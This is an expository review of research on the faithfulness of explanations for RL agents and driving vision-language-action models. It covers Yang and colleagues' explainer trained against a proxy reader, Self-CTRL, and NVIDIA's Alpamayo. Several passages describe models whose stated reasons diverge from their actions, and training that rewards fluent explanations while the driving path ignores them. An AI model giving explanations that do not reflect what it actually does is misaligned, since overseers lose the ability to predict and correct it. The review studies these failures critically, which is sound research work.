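The rules that imitated the agent best earned the lowest reward. So a high reward shows that the rules are a usable controller, but it is poor evidence that they describe the agent. Where the loss in performance is acceptable, Terra and colleagues suggest using the rules instead of the agent. The buyer could avoid the problem this way, because the rules would then be the policy itself and so a faithful explanation of it.

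But such explanations are not easy to read. The antenna explanations contain about 17 to 21 conditions, each of which can combine up to five measurements. SySLLM's summaries are far more readable but can't be run. Admoni (2026) accepts in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that as explanations become more abstract and fluent, it gets harder to tell whether they reflect what the agent does.

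### Describing the game from memory

In such fluent summaries, an LLM may describe how it already knows people usually play a familiar game, instead of describing the agent in the log. SySLLM's prompt includes the goal of opening the door, so GPT-4 Turbo could have written that the agent looks for a key and a door without reading the log. But it can't have relied only on memory, because its summary of the random agent described toggling doors repeatedly and dropping keys without using them.

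Suntharamoorthy and colleagues tested the objection by hiding which game an agent was playing. They collected 91 failures by RL agents, 47 in a game about crossing a frozen lake and 44 in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land upright between two markers. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama 3.2 each explained every failure twice, once from a short prompt and once from a long one, producing 546 explanations. The models wrote another 132 explanations of the Lunar Lander failures from prompts that left out the game's name and reversed the representation of the spacecraft's state.

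When the game's name was hidden, the explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, although they scored the same or better on qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. DeepSeek-R1's explanations became more correct. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 rely partly on memorized information about the game. They noted that the differences were modest and that their changes may not have fully disguised the game. GPT-5 graded all the explanations, including its own, and one of the researchers checked the grades.

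Correctness may also have dropped because hiding the game's name deprives an LLM of legitimate information, such as the fact that the object is a spacecraft and should land upright. Knowing the game seems to have helped GPT-5 and Llama 3.2, presumably because the agents were failing at the standard task in ordinary ways. The objection is most serious for an agent that does something unexpected, and hiding the game's name doesn't test that case.

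A more informative test would keep the game and change the agent, as in the rescue experiments that exposed GPT-4's default assumption. People also have default assumptions in games. When Towers and colleagues showed participants descriptions of Ms. Pac-Man's next action, each of the four goals was correct 100 times, but participants chose "survive" 144 times and "eat energy pills and ghosts" only 59 times. A hard test for SySLLM would be an agent trained to collect keys and leave the door shut, with a prompt that doesn't mention the door as the goal.

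## Training a language model to explain decisions so that others can infer them

The explainers for the rescue agents, the MiniGrid agents and the water tanks use off-the-shelf LLMs with no training in explaining agents. The researchers improved what went into the prompts, but the explanations could still rest on assumptions, such as GPT-4's assumption that any agent in a rescue mission will rescue. Yang and colleagues train the explainer itself, rewarding it when a reader can infer the agent's decision from its explanation. They use the same method for an RL agent in a fighting game, teams of household robots, and LLMs answering multiple-choice questions.

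### A reward for each sentence

The first version of the work, *Policy-to-Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), sets out the basic reward. One of its tests uses battles between small teams of units in the video game StarCraft II. The researchers trained an RL policy to control one team and recorded 2,000 stretches of play. The explainer reads four consecutive steps from one unit's point of view, including positions, health and all of the unit's actions except the last. It then writes an analysis that should let a reader work out the missing action.

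The researchers hide the action from the explainer because an explainer that knew the unit had attacked enemy 0 could earn almost the whole reward by writing "It attacked enemy 0", and its sentences about reasons would add almost nothing.

Human readers are slow and expensive, so a second LLM, called the proxy, takes their place. It receives the situation, the explanation so far and the start of a sentence about what the missing action is. The system measures how strongly the proxy favours each possible ending, such as "north" or "attack enemy 0", and converts these scores into probabilities. The reward for the k-th sentence is the change in the probability of the true decision a:

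$$r_k = p(a \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_k) - p(a \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1})$$

where c is the context and s₁ to s_k are the sentences so far. Suppose the proxy gives the true action a probability of 0.20 before it reads any explanation, then 0.25, 0.70 and 0.65 after the first, second and third sentences. The sentences earn 0.05, 0.45 and −0.05.

These rewards add up to 0.45, the final probability minus the initial one. The initial probability is the same for every explanation of this action, so the best explanation is the one that leaves the proxy most confident in the true action. Rewarding each sentence separately helps the explainer learn which sentences raised that confidence. The explainer learns through PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common RL algorithm that makes well-rewarded text more likely and limits how far the model can change in one update.

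### The egg roll and the flow model

A proxy can misjudge a good explanation. In one legal question, a woman slips on an egg roll that had been on a restaurant floor for quite some time without the owner knowing. In options A and B she wins her lawsuit, in A because the egg roll made the premises unsafe, and in B, the correct answer, because it had been there for a substantial time. The explainer wrote that the owner should have been aware of the hazard after so long, which clearly points to B. The proxy nevertheless gave A a probability of 0.93 and B only 0.07, so the explanation would have received very little reward.

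Yang and colleagues therefore put another model, a rectified flow, between the proxy and the reward. Rectified flows are best known from image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3, where they turn random noise into pictures. Here the flow turns noise into a judgement about the options. With four options, a judgement is four numbers, which can be treated as a point in four-dimensional space.

To train the flow, the researchers pair a random point z₀ with one of the proxy's judgements z₁, and imagine a straight line from the first to the second. A neural network v has to say, for any point on the way, in which direction and how fast to move. Its loss is

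$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|(z_1 - z_0) - v(t, z_t)\big\|^2, \qquad z_t = t z_1 + (1-t) z_0$$

where t runs from 0 at the random point to 1 at the judgement. For example, let z₀ be (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1) and z₁ be (0.05, 0.90, 0.03, 0.02). Halfway along, the point is (0.175, 0.35, 0.265, 0.06), and the correct output there is the difference between the two ends, (−0.25, 1.10, −0.47, −0.08). After training on many such pairs, the flow can start from a fresh random point and follow the network's directions in a few steps to a new judgement.

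The network's output must also depend on the explanation being scored, so an attention layer connects the network to the proxy's last layer, where the proxy has processed the question, the options and the explanation. The flow can pick up details there that the proxy's final answer does not reflect. In the egg-roll case it gave B 0.93 and A 0.05, although this example was not in its training data. (Its four numbers add up to 1.17, so they are scores rather than true probabilities.) Option B and the explanation share the word "substantial", and the flow may have responded to this overlap more than to the law of negligence, but the reward is the same either way.

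Training goes in rounds:

1. The explainer writes three explanations for each training example.
2. The proxy judges them, and the researchers keep those for which it ranks the true decision first.
3. The flow learns to reproduce the proxy's judgements on these successful cases.
4. The flow judges all the explanations, including those the proxy got wrong, and PPO trains the explainer on the resulting rewards.

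The researchers stop after two rounds because a third brought little improvement.

In step 4, the flow has access to the question as well as the explanation, so it might find the right option by itself and reward a bad explanation. In the first version, the flow picked the true decision for about half of the explanations that had misled the proxy. Yang and colleagues argue that most of that half were good explanations, because rewarding bad ones would have made the explainer worse in the next round, and it got better. The improvement is reasonable evidence that the rewards were right on average, though some bad explanations may still have earned them.

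### A theorem that does not explain the gains

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about the flow. They assume that the proxy's judgement equals what people would have judged plus random noise that averages zero. The noise has standard deviation σ_r for each option. The flow starts from noise with standard deviation σ, which the researchers have to choose without knowing σ_r. The theorem limits the error that remains to

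$$L\,\sqrt{|A|}\;|\sigma_r - \sigma|$$

where |A| is the number of options and L limits how much the flow can stretch the distance between two points. The error is a Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one cloud of judgements has to move to coincide with another. For the proxy without a flow, the corresponding figure is √|A| σ_r.

With four options, true noise of 1.0 and no flow, the error is 2 × 1.0 = 2.0. If the researchers assume noise of 0.9 and L is 1, the flow adds an error of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. So a decent guess about the noise would remove most of the error.

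However, one step of the proof treats the distance between the proxy's judgements and the true ones as zero, while a lemma in the same appendix gives this distance as √|A| σ_r, or 2.0 in the example. Adding this distance back would give 2.2, which is no better than using the proxy directly.

The numbers are also hard to reconcile with probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, because noise of 1.0 would constantly push them outside that range. The main experiments start the flow from noise of 1.0. If the true noise is 0.2, the theorem allows an error of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 with the flow, compared with 0.4 without it. When L is 1, the flow has the lower error bound only if the true noise is above 0.5.

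Yang and colleagues varied the starting noise in an experiment:

| Assumed variance σ² | StarCraft | MMLU | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.2% | 75.9% | 80.9% |
| 1 | 76.4% | 77.2% | 80.4% |
| 5 | 76.1% | 78.1% | 78.3% |

*Share of decisions inferred correctly from the explanation.*

They interpret this stability as confirming the theorem's prediction. But the theorem's limit depends on how well the assumed noise matches the true noise. σ rises from 0.71 to 2.24 between the first and last rows, so with four options and L = 1, the limit must be at least 1.5 in one of those rows, whatever the true noise is. If the match mattered much in practice, accuracy should have dropped somewhere, but it hardly changed, and on MMLU it was highest with the largest assumed noise.

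A more basic problem is that the reward uses only the average of the flow's judgements. Noise that averages zero leaves that average unchanged, so the raw proxy would push the explainer in the same direction, only less steadily. Steadiness may matter, since randomly flipping 3% of the final rewards lowered MMLU accuracy from 77.2% to 74.3%, even though such flips don't change which explanations earn more on average. But in the egg-roll case, the proxy strongly favoured the wrong option and would have produced the same 0.93 if given the same explanation again, so its error was not this kind of noise.

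The gains more likely come from the selection in step 2. The flow learns only from cases in which the proxy ranked the true decision first, and the researchers need to know the true decision to select them. Information about the right answers therefore enters the flow, which learns to recognise signs of them in the proxy's last layer. The first version of the paper supports this reading. Without the attention layer, accuracy was 52.2% in StarCraft, 56.3% on MMLU and 58.4% on MathQA, compared with 57.8%, 67.3% and 74.7% with no flow at all. The attention layer is not part of the theorem, and a flow without one would still have removed noise.

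### How often readers inferred the decision

MMLU is a collection of exam questions with four options, from which Yang and colleagues took professional law, medicine, accounting and psychology. MathQA consists of mathematical word problems with five. In the main comparison, an LLM read each explanation and inferred the decision:

| Test | Trained with the flow's rewards | Trained with the proxy's own rewards | Best rival method |
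|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 76.4% | 64.0% | 72.2% |
| MMLU | 77.2% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| MathQA | 80.4% | 69.4% | 76.3% |

The competing models include some trained on preferred and rejected explanations and others trained to reason step by step. The flow beats the proxy's own rewards by 7 to 12 percentage points, so it clearly helps, regardless of the theorem's value. Its lead over the best competing model is smaller. On MMLU, that lead is 1.9 points, or about 15 of roughly 810 test questions, which could be due to chance.

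Much of the explainer's ability comes from learning to imitate explanations written by OpenAI's o1-mini before it receives any rewards. When Yang and colleagues left out this stage, accuracy fell to 45.7% in StarCraft, 60.5% on MMLU and 63.4% on MathQA. The StarCraft result was still higher than those of the competing methods, but at least one of them did slightly better on MMLU and at least one on MathQA. The researchers suggest that without good examples, too few explanations succeed with the proxy, so the flow has little to learn from.

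An LLM can be swayed by phrases that mean little to people, so the human test is an important check. Participants saw explanations from several methods in random order and said which answer each one was leading to. They were right 89.2% of the time with this method and 63.5% with the next-best method, so the explainer had evidently not just learned to exploit the proxy.

But a sample from the questionnaire shows that participants were really judging whether the maths was correct. In the sample problem, a shopkeeper sells an article at a 5% discount and makes a profit of 31.1%, and the task is to find the profit without the discount. The answer is 38%. One explanation sets up the right equation but solves it incorrectly and gets 33.1%, which is not one of the answer options. Nobody could infer the "decision" from this explanation, because its algebra is wrong. Participants also saw the maths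 problem itself, and the researchers encouraged them to look up anything outside their expertise, so some may have worked out the answer for themselves.

The household test has a similar problem. In AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms, teams of two to four robots with different skills have to complete jobs such as switching on the television and putting a keychain on the coffee table. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to expand eight suitable tasks to 59. They trained an RL policy on these tasks, then trained the explainer on recordings of the policy's successes on 70% of them. They measured how often the robots completed the remaining 18 or so tasks with the explainer's help. Each of these tasks accounts for more than five percentage points of the success rate, so small differences between methods mean little. More importantly, the explainer's prompt includes an instruction to help the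 robots break the task into steps. An explainer that planned better than the RL policy would therefore score better, even if its text described something the policy would never do.

### Whose decisions are these?

For MMLU and MathQA, the "decision" is the answer key, not an agent's own answer. To create the starting examples, the researchers gave o1-mini each question with its correct answer and asked for an explanation that did not reveal the answer. For the bad examples, they supplied a random wrong answer. An explainer trained this way has to solve the problem and write up the solution so that a reader can follow it to the end.

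Other researchers use nearly the same reward to train problem solving. *RLPR* (2025) rewards a model's reasoning according to the probability that the model then gives to the reference answer. It averages the probabilities of the individual words, because multiplying them makes the reward too sensitive to small variations such as synonyms. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) also trains a model against reference answers, without a separate program to check the model's answers. Yang and colleagues do something close to this on MMLU and MathQA, with explanations in place of reasoning and decisions in place of reference answers, but they also use a separate reader and reward each sentence. They compare their explainer with methods for training reasoning, and the abstract of their paper's first version mentions improved accuracy on the original tasks as a benefit.

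An explainer that always argues for the correct option helps someone who wants the right answer, but a third party overseeing an agent needs to know what the agent will do, including when it is wrong. Suppose an LLM agent gets 80% of legal questions right. Readers who follow this explainer will infer the agent's answer 80% of the time, which looks as good as any result in the table, but they will never infer it when the agent is wrong. If the agent chooses A in the egg-roll case, for example, the explanation about how long the egg roll lay there will lead readers to B.

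Such an explainer could still be useful, because a supervisor who reads an argument for B and sees the agent choose A has a reason to look more closely. But this is a second opinion, and it helps only if the explainer is right where the agent is wrong. If both make the same mistake, the explanation will argue convincingly for the agent's wrong answer. Even when they disagree, the supervisor doesn't learn why the agent preferred A, which they would need to know to predict its next mistake.

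Researchers could also use this method with an agent's own answers in place of the answer key. The reward would then favour explanations that lead readers to A whenever the agent chose A. But training on ordinary data might not achieve much. If the agent is right 80% of the time, an explainer can get most of the reward by solving the problems itself. Learning the agent's particular mistakes would be harder and would add at most the remaining fifth. Poché and colleagues recommend that tests of explanations over-represent the explained model's errors, and doing the same in training would make sense.

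### Predicting the action, then supplying a reason

The StarCraft task does not have the problem with the answer key, because the missing actions come from a trained RL agent. The explainer reached 76.4%, with a dozen actions to choose from in the printed example, so it must have learned some of this agent's habits. How much it learned is less clear, because a unit that attacked enemy 0 in the last step will often do so again. A useful comparison would be the score from always guessing that the unit repeats its last action.

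The reasons in the explanations are more doubtful than the predictions. In an example of a successful explanation, the unit has moved south, stopped and moved west, with no enemies in sight. The explainer writes that the unit now moves north, probably to get a better vantage point or avoid threats, and that it may have preferred north to east for better cover or a better view. An earlier version of the explainer had argued that the unit would move east to restore the formation. Both explanations sound like plausible military commentary. The explanation for north got a better reward because the unit did go north, and it would have got the same reward if the unit had gone north for a different reason.

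An explainer that isn't shown the decision can still give one away. It can guess the action, name it and add a plausible story, and the reader then needs only the name. Yang and colleagues address this with a test that masks any decision an explanation states outright. This is a sensible precaution against the crudest shortcut, but the remaining text can still reveal the answer. One MathQA explanation consists of little more than "101.25 − 0.25", so any reader can do the subtraction and choose 101.

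Poché and colleagues found the same weakness in a different kind of masking. They replaced the names of a classifier's categories with labels such as "Class_0", so that readers would have to learn each label's meaning from the explanations. They then added a trivial explanation that linked "Class_0" to the word "surgeon". This explanation beat every genuine method they tested with these labels, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They note that removing the word "surgeon" wouldn't be enough either, because a synonym would work just as well.

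*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) offers a way to separate these effects. It first checks whether a reader can infer the decision from the explanation alone, without seeing the situation. If so, the explanation leaks the decision. For leaking and non-leaking explanations separately, it then subtracts the reader's accuracy without the explanation from their accuracy with it, and averages the two differences:

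$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1)$$

where LAS₀ is the gain from explanations that don't leak and LAS₁ the gain from those that do. Suppose 80% of explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20% raise it by 2. The ordinary average gain would be 24.4 points, but the adjusted figure is 16, because the many leaking explanations no longer dominate it. Leaking is not necessarily a fault, since a good reason for turning left may well reveal that the robot turned left. The adjustment only prevents an explainer from getting a high score by leaking more often.

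Yang and colleagues do not report the reader's accuracy without an explanation, so their figures do not show how much the explanations improve it. Their reward subtracts the proxy's initial guess, but the 77.2% accuracy on MMLU includes any questions that the reader would have got right unaided. The methods can still be compared with each other because they all face the same questions and the same reader.

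Yang and colleagues argue that their approach works for any agent, however opaque, and guarantees "behavioral (functional) faithfulness", meaning agreement with what the agent does. Such agreement is a reasonable aim for an operator who only has to anticipate the next move. But "guarantees" is too strong, because readers misjudge nearly a quarter of the StarCraft actions, and the exam questions involved no agent whose behaviour the explanations could agree with. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't explain random actions, which have no consistent rationale.

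### Rewards based on what the agent does

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) used imaginary coins to test the effect of a reward that depends on actual behaviour. A language model was trained to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own bias. The training data also stated the bias for 50 of the coins, but contained only sequences for the others. At first, the model couldn't accurately say how often its own sequences for these other coins came up heads. Across 40 of them, the R² between stated and actual frequencies was −0.23, so giving the average frequency for every coin would have been more accurate.

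The researchers then rewarded the model for naming a bias that made its own sequences likely. Say the training data had 70% heads for a coin, but the model has learned it imperfectly and produces six heads in ten flips. The log-likelihood of these flips is

$$6\ln(0.6) + 4\ln(0.4) \approx -6.73$$

if the model states a bias of 0.6, and −6.96 if it states 0.7. The reward therefore favours 0.6, the truth about the model, over 0.7, the truth about the coin. An answer key would have taught it to say 0.7. After training, R² rose to 0.65 for the 40 coins and reached 0.64 for ten others that this stage of training had never used.

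Pres and colleagues applied the same idea to refusals. A language model states in two or three sentences its rule for handling a type of request, such as one that encourages discrimination, and independently answers actual requests of that type. A panel of LLM judges scores whether the answer follows the stated rule, and the rule earns a reward if it does. An outside model that predicted refusals from these rules improved from 36% to 92%. By this standard, "I refuse if and only if the request contains the word 'bomb'" would be a good explanation if it were true, and it would help a supervisor by revealing a bad policy.

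Because the model is explaining itself, the reward can also change its behaviour to fit its rule. Pres and colleagues did this too, cutting the model's failures on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%. An external explainer like the one for StarCraft does not change the agent, so it can earn more reward only by changing the text. But the main idea still applies. If the explainer for a legal agent had to make that agent's own answers predictable, including its mistakes, it would no longer be rewarded for arguing for the correct option when the agent got it wrong.

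### When the readers are people

Even with a better target, it would be unclear whether an LLM can stand in for human readers. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a different task, in which people decide whether a person or an AI wrote a short social-media post. The explainer sees the post and lists things to look for, such as informal words or neatly balanced phrases, without giving a verdict. Its reward increases with the probability that readers decide correctly. The target is explicitly the truth about who wrote the post, and there is no agent whose decision needs explaining.

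The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who had read explanations by leading LLMs. They trained a small model to predict how people would decide after reading a given post and explanation, and used its predictions as the reward. For comparison, they repeated the whole procedure with decisions by an LLM that had been told to act as a human reader. New participants then judged new posts:

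| Explanations shown | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| Trained on an LLM's decisions | 55.2% |
| Trained on people's decisions | 63.8% |

Explanations trained to match people's preferences did no better than those trained on the LLM's decisions. This fits the gap Admoni and colleagues found with SySLLM between liking explanations and using them.

The LLM was a poor substitute for people because it needed little help from the explanations. With the original explanations, it judged 76.4% of posts correctly, compared with 51.3% for people. Shu and colleagues suspect that it could already recognise AI-written text. An explanation that only confirmed what it could already detect would be enough for the LLM but would not help people. The explanations also often suggested the wrong answer. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of explanations drew attention to signs of AI writing after training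 on people's decisions, compared with fewer than 40% under any other training or prompting method.

Yang and colleagues' proxy could have the same weakness on exam questions, because it may already know some of the law or mathematics. Their participants did much better on maths problems than this result suggests, perhaps because most people can follow a worked solution to the end, whereas a list of stylistic clues leaves them to decide what the clues imply. Explanations of a robot's movements might fall between the two. To find out, a hospital would have to show nurses the delivery robot's explanations and record where they expect the robot to go. Going by Shu and colleagues' work, the hospital might need thousands of these predictions before training could start.

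## A driving model that states its reason before it steers

The explainers discussed so far were separate from the agents, so their explanations could not affect the agents' decisions. Alpamayo, a family of driving models from the chip maker NVIDIA, writes its reason before it acts, so the reason can influence the action. It combines a language model, a driving-path generator and RL training in one agent. At its launch, NVIDIA described explainability as "critical to scaling trust and safety" in intelligent vehicles.

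### From camera images to a sentence to a path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that receives the last few camera images, the car's recent movements and sometimes a navigation instruction such as "turn left". Its language model writes a short text, called a chain of causation, that names a driving decision and what in the scene led to it, such as slowing down because the light ahead is red. A second network, the action generator, then produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds. It uses the same kind of flow model as Yang and colleagues to turn random noise into an acceleration and a curvature for every tenth of a second.

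While the language model reads the images and writes its text, it stores intermediate results for every patch of image and every word. As Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, explain, the action generator can consult this whole store in each of its layers. So the probability of a given reason and path is

$$P(\text{reason}, \text{path} \mid \text{scene}) = P(\text{reason} \mid \text{scene}) \times P(\text{path} \mid \text{reason}, \text{scene})$$

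Most of the difficulty comes from including the scene in the last factor. The generator needs the images because "slow down" doesn't determine the 128 numbers that make up a path. But when the text mentions a pedestrian, the generator can find the pedestrian in the images instead of using the text. The text could therefore have no influence on the path, and a passenger who read it would not notice.

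### Reasons from people who were not driving

To teach the model to write reasons, the researchers needed videos of human driving with a reason attached to each decision. Existing collections contained many vague remarks, such as that the driver should be cautious, so they listed 15 possible decisions, seven about speed and eight about steering, and tied every reason to one or two of them.

For most clips, the labeling centered on a moment about half a second before the driver began to brake or steer. Annotators first watched the two seconds before this moment and marked everything that might influence the driver. They then watched the next six seconds, picked the decision and wrote a reason that cited only things they had already marked. This prevents a label from attributing the braking to a pedestrian who stepped out later. People labeled roughly a tenth of the data, and language models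 such as GPT-5 labeled the rest by a similar procedure. The finished dataset has 700,000 video segments.

Unlike the Frogger players in the study by Ehsan and colleagues, who explained their own moves, the annotators here had to guess at someone else's reasons. A driver who braked because she was lost may appear in the data as having braked for the car ahead. The model thus learns both to write what an attentive observer would say about a human driver and to move as the driver did. Nothing at this stage forces the movement to depend on the text, and the researchers list contradictions between the two as a known weakness.

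### Rewarding agreement between reason and path

They tried to fix this with RL. The model produces several pairs of reason and path for the same scene, and training makes the pairs that score above the group's average more likely. A pair can earn three kinds of reward:

- For the reason, another AI model compares the text with the label and grades it from 0 to 5.
- For consistency, a program translates the path into simple movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". The pair gets 1 if these match the text in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.
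- For the path, the reward is higher the closer the car stays to the human driver's route, with penalties for collisions and jerky movements.

| Training | Distance from the human path | Grade for the reason | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| RL for the reason | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| RL for the reason and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
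| RL for the reason, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row shows a risk of training a model to give better explanations. When the researchers rewarded only the reason, its grade rose by 45%, but the path agreed with the reason less often than before. The model had learned to write more like the annotators without driving accordingly. The consistency reward raised agreement to 37% above its starting value and brought the path closer to the human driver's.

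The rule behind the consistency score is coarse, however. A text and path get the full score even if the text gives a cyclist as the reason for slowing down and the car is braking for a red light. Training can also earn the reward by changing either the text or the path, much as Pres and colleagues trained a language model's refusals to fit its stated rules. A text that adapts to a path the generator would have produced anyway scores as well as one that guides the path.

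Reasons seem to make the model drive better. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, Alpamayo-R1 left the road 11% of the time, compared with 17% for a version trained on paths alone. It also had fewer close encounters, 3% against 4%, though that difference is well within the margin of error. The comparison can't show whether the text helps while the car is driving or only helped during training, because the other version neither learned from reasons nor wrote any. Good driving also doesn't require a large model that reasons in words. In KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a 68-million-parameter policy that drives from camera images alone outperformed Alpamayo 1 and the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator.

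### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is faithful

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning, which states the model's actual reason for an action, from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. Reasoning can be one without being the other. Writing about a junction might help the language model process it, and so improve the path, even if the sentence gives the wrong reason for braking. A sentence may also faithfully report a terrible reason.

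Researchers compared Alpamayo before and after RL on 200 samples. An annotator saw the image and both versions' reasoning texts, and judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's. The RL version's path improved most reliably where its text was also better. But it often improved where both texts misdescribed the scene, and even where the earlier version's text was better.

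The text may still influence the driving even when only the driving improves. For example, "Slow down for the car ahead" could trigger the braking both before and after the braking gets smoother. It is harder to see how a worse text could lead to a better path. The results are only suggestive, though, because they come from one annotator and 200 samples split into several groups, and Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive.

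### Overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right"

An intervention is a more direct test. If the model has written that it will keep its lane, a researcher can replace this with "turn right", leave the images unchanged and let the generator produce a path. If the text controls the action, the path should turn right. Researchers make similar edits to the reasoning of text-only models, where they only need to check whether the answer changes.

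Foutter and colleagues base their definition of mechanistic faithfulness on this test. They divide the text into a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and require each step to depend only on the one before:

$$\text{scene} \to \text{description} \to \text{justification} \to \text{manoeuvre} \to \text{path}$$

Alpamayo can't satisfy this definition because its generator also sees the scene, and probably no car should satisfy it. A good driver ignores an instruction to turn right if there is a wall on the right, and even on an open road has to look at a bend to follow it. A more sensible requirement would be that the text changes the path as much as it should in the circumstances, but someone would have to define how much that is.

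Interventions are also impractical to train on directly, according to Foutter and colleagues. They use five checks instead, which need only the images, the text and the path:

1. The description fits the images.
2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
4. The path carries out the manoeuvre.
5. The path also fits the justification.

The last check is meant to catch a path that performs the stated manoeuvre in a way the justification doesn't support. For example, a car changing lanes to get round a fallen tree should do so before it reaches the tree.

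An explanation can pass all five checks and still be unfaithful. The generator could compute the whole path from the images while the language model uses the same images to write a sensible explanation that happens to match the path. This would be easy on an ordinary road, since most competent observers would agree on what to do and why.

Foutter and colleagues also prove that any mechanistically faithful model will pass if the checker makes no mistakes. But the proof assumes that when one step causes the next, the two also fit together sensibly. A model might see a pedestrian who isn't there, write this down and brake because of what it wrote. Its text would faithfully explain the braking but fail the first check. That check tests whether the model sees correctly, which is worth knowing but is separate from whether its explanation is faithful.

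### Training against the five checks

To turn the checks into a reward, the researchers trained a critic called Pinocchio, a language model with vision that estimates the probability that each check holds. It learned from labels by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Leaving out the weights and a term for correct formatting, the planner's reward was

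$$r = -\text{(distance from the human path)} + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \ln c_i$$

where c_i is Pinocchio's probability for check i. The logarithm makes blatant contradictions expensive. A check with a probability of 0.5 costs the planner 0.7, while one with a probability of 0.01 costs it 4.6.

The researchers trained the planner on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 German scenes. It passed all five checks in 61.4% of them, compared with 57.5% for a planner rewarded for reasoning like an expert and 43.4% for one rewarded only for an accurate path. The paper's abstract reports these gaps as improvements of 4% and 18%, which are percentage points. The new planner's paths averaged 4.32 metres from the human path, slightly farther than the 4.17 metres of the planner rewarded only for accuracy.

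The new planner's lead over the expert-reasoning planner comes entirely from the last two checks, which test whether the path fits the text. It did worse on the first check, where its descriptions fitted the images in 69.2% of cases, against 76.9% for the expert-reasoning planner. So its text was less accurate about what was on the road, even though it better indicated what the car would do. Gemini graded the final test and also supplied the labels that trained the new planner's critic, which favours the new planner.

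Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations. They used Gemini to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 German scenes, and counted how often a model both recognised the hazard in its text and responded with a matching path. Their planner did both 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo 1.5, in five scenes (7.6%) against three (4.6%). That difference could easily be chance, and the two models also differ in much besides the Pinocchio reward. The low totals for both models are more informative than the difference between them.

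### Editing the reasons of finished models

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues ran the overwriting test on four existing models. They edited each model's own text, left the images unchanged and measured how far the path moved. Because rewording alone can shift a path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. For comparison, they also measured the shift with the cameras blanked out. The table covers the three models they tested on 349 events from NVIDIA's driving data. AutoVLA, from another research group, writes its path in the same stream as its reasoning and has no separate generator.

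| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 0.67 m | 0.22 m | 0.01 m |
| Text replaced with filler | 0.44 m | 0.03 m | 0.10 m |
| Decision from another scene | 0.11 m | 0.07 m | 0.48 m |
| Decision negated | 0.04 m | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Decision rewritten to be wrong | 0.26 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 m | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

*Average movement of the path. All rows except the last show movement beyond that caused by a paraphrase.*

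Removing AutoVLA's text affected its driving more than replacing it with the wrong text, so the content of its reasons seems to matter less than their presence. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its reason had no more effect than rewording it, presumably because the generator could get what it needed from the images, but a wrong reason did shift the path. The text can therefore influence the path, but it would be wrong to say that the car slowed down because of what it wrote if it would have slowed down just as much without writing anything.

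Alpamayo 1.5 was more sensitive to all three content changes than Alpamayo-R1, whose public version had no RL training. This is some evidence that RL strengthens the link, though NVIDIA also added features to the newer model, such as support for navigation guidance.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling is weak, since even the largest effect on Alpamayo 1.5 was only 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and how far the path should move depends on the edit. If "nudge right" becomes "nudge left", the path should move by a metre or two. If "stop" becomes "proceed" at 10 metres per second, the endpoint should move by tens of metres, unless there really is a pedestrian in the way, in which case it shouldn't move. The average mixes all of these cases. It would be more informative to compare each path with what a careful driver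 would do on reading the edited sentence.

The researchers also erased from the images the object that a model had named as important, along with its shadow and reflections, and had the model generate a new reason and path. Encouragingly, the new reasons never mentioned the missing object, but the paths did not always change to match. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, its new reason was to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path was almost the same as before. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

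They found a mismatch even without editing anything. When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes from the same data and in 187 of 202 from another collection.

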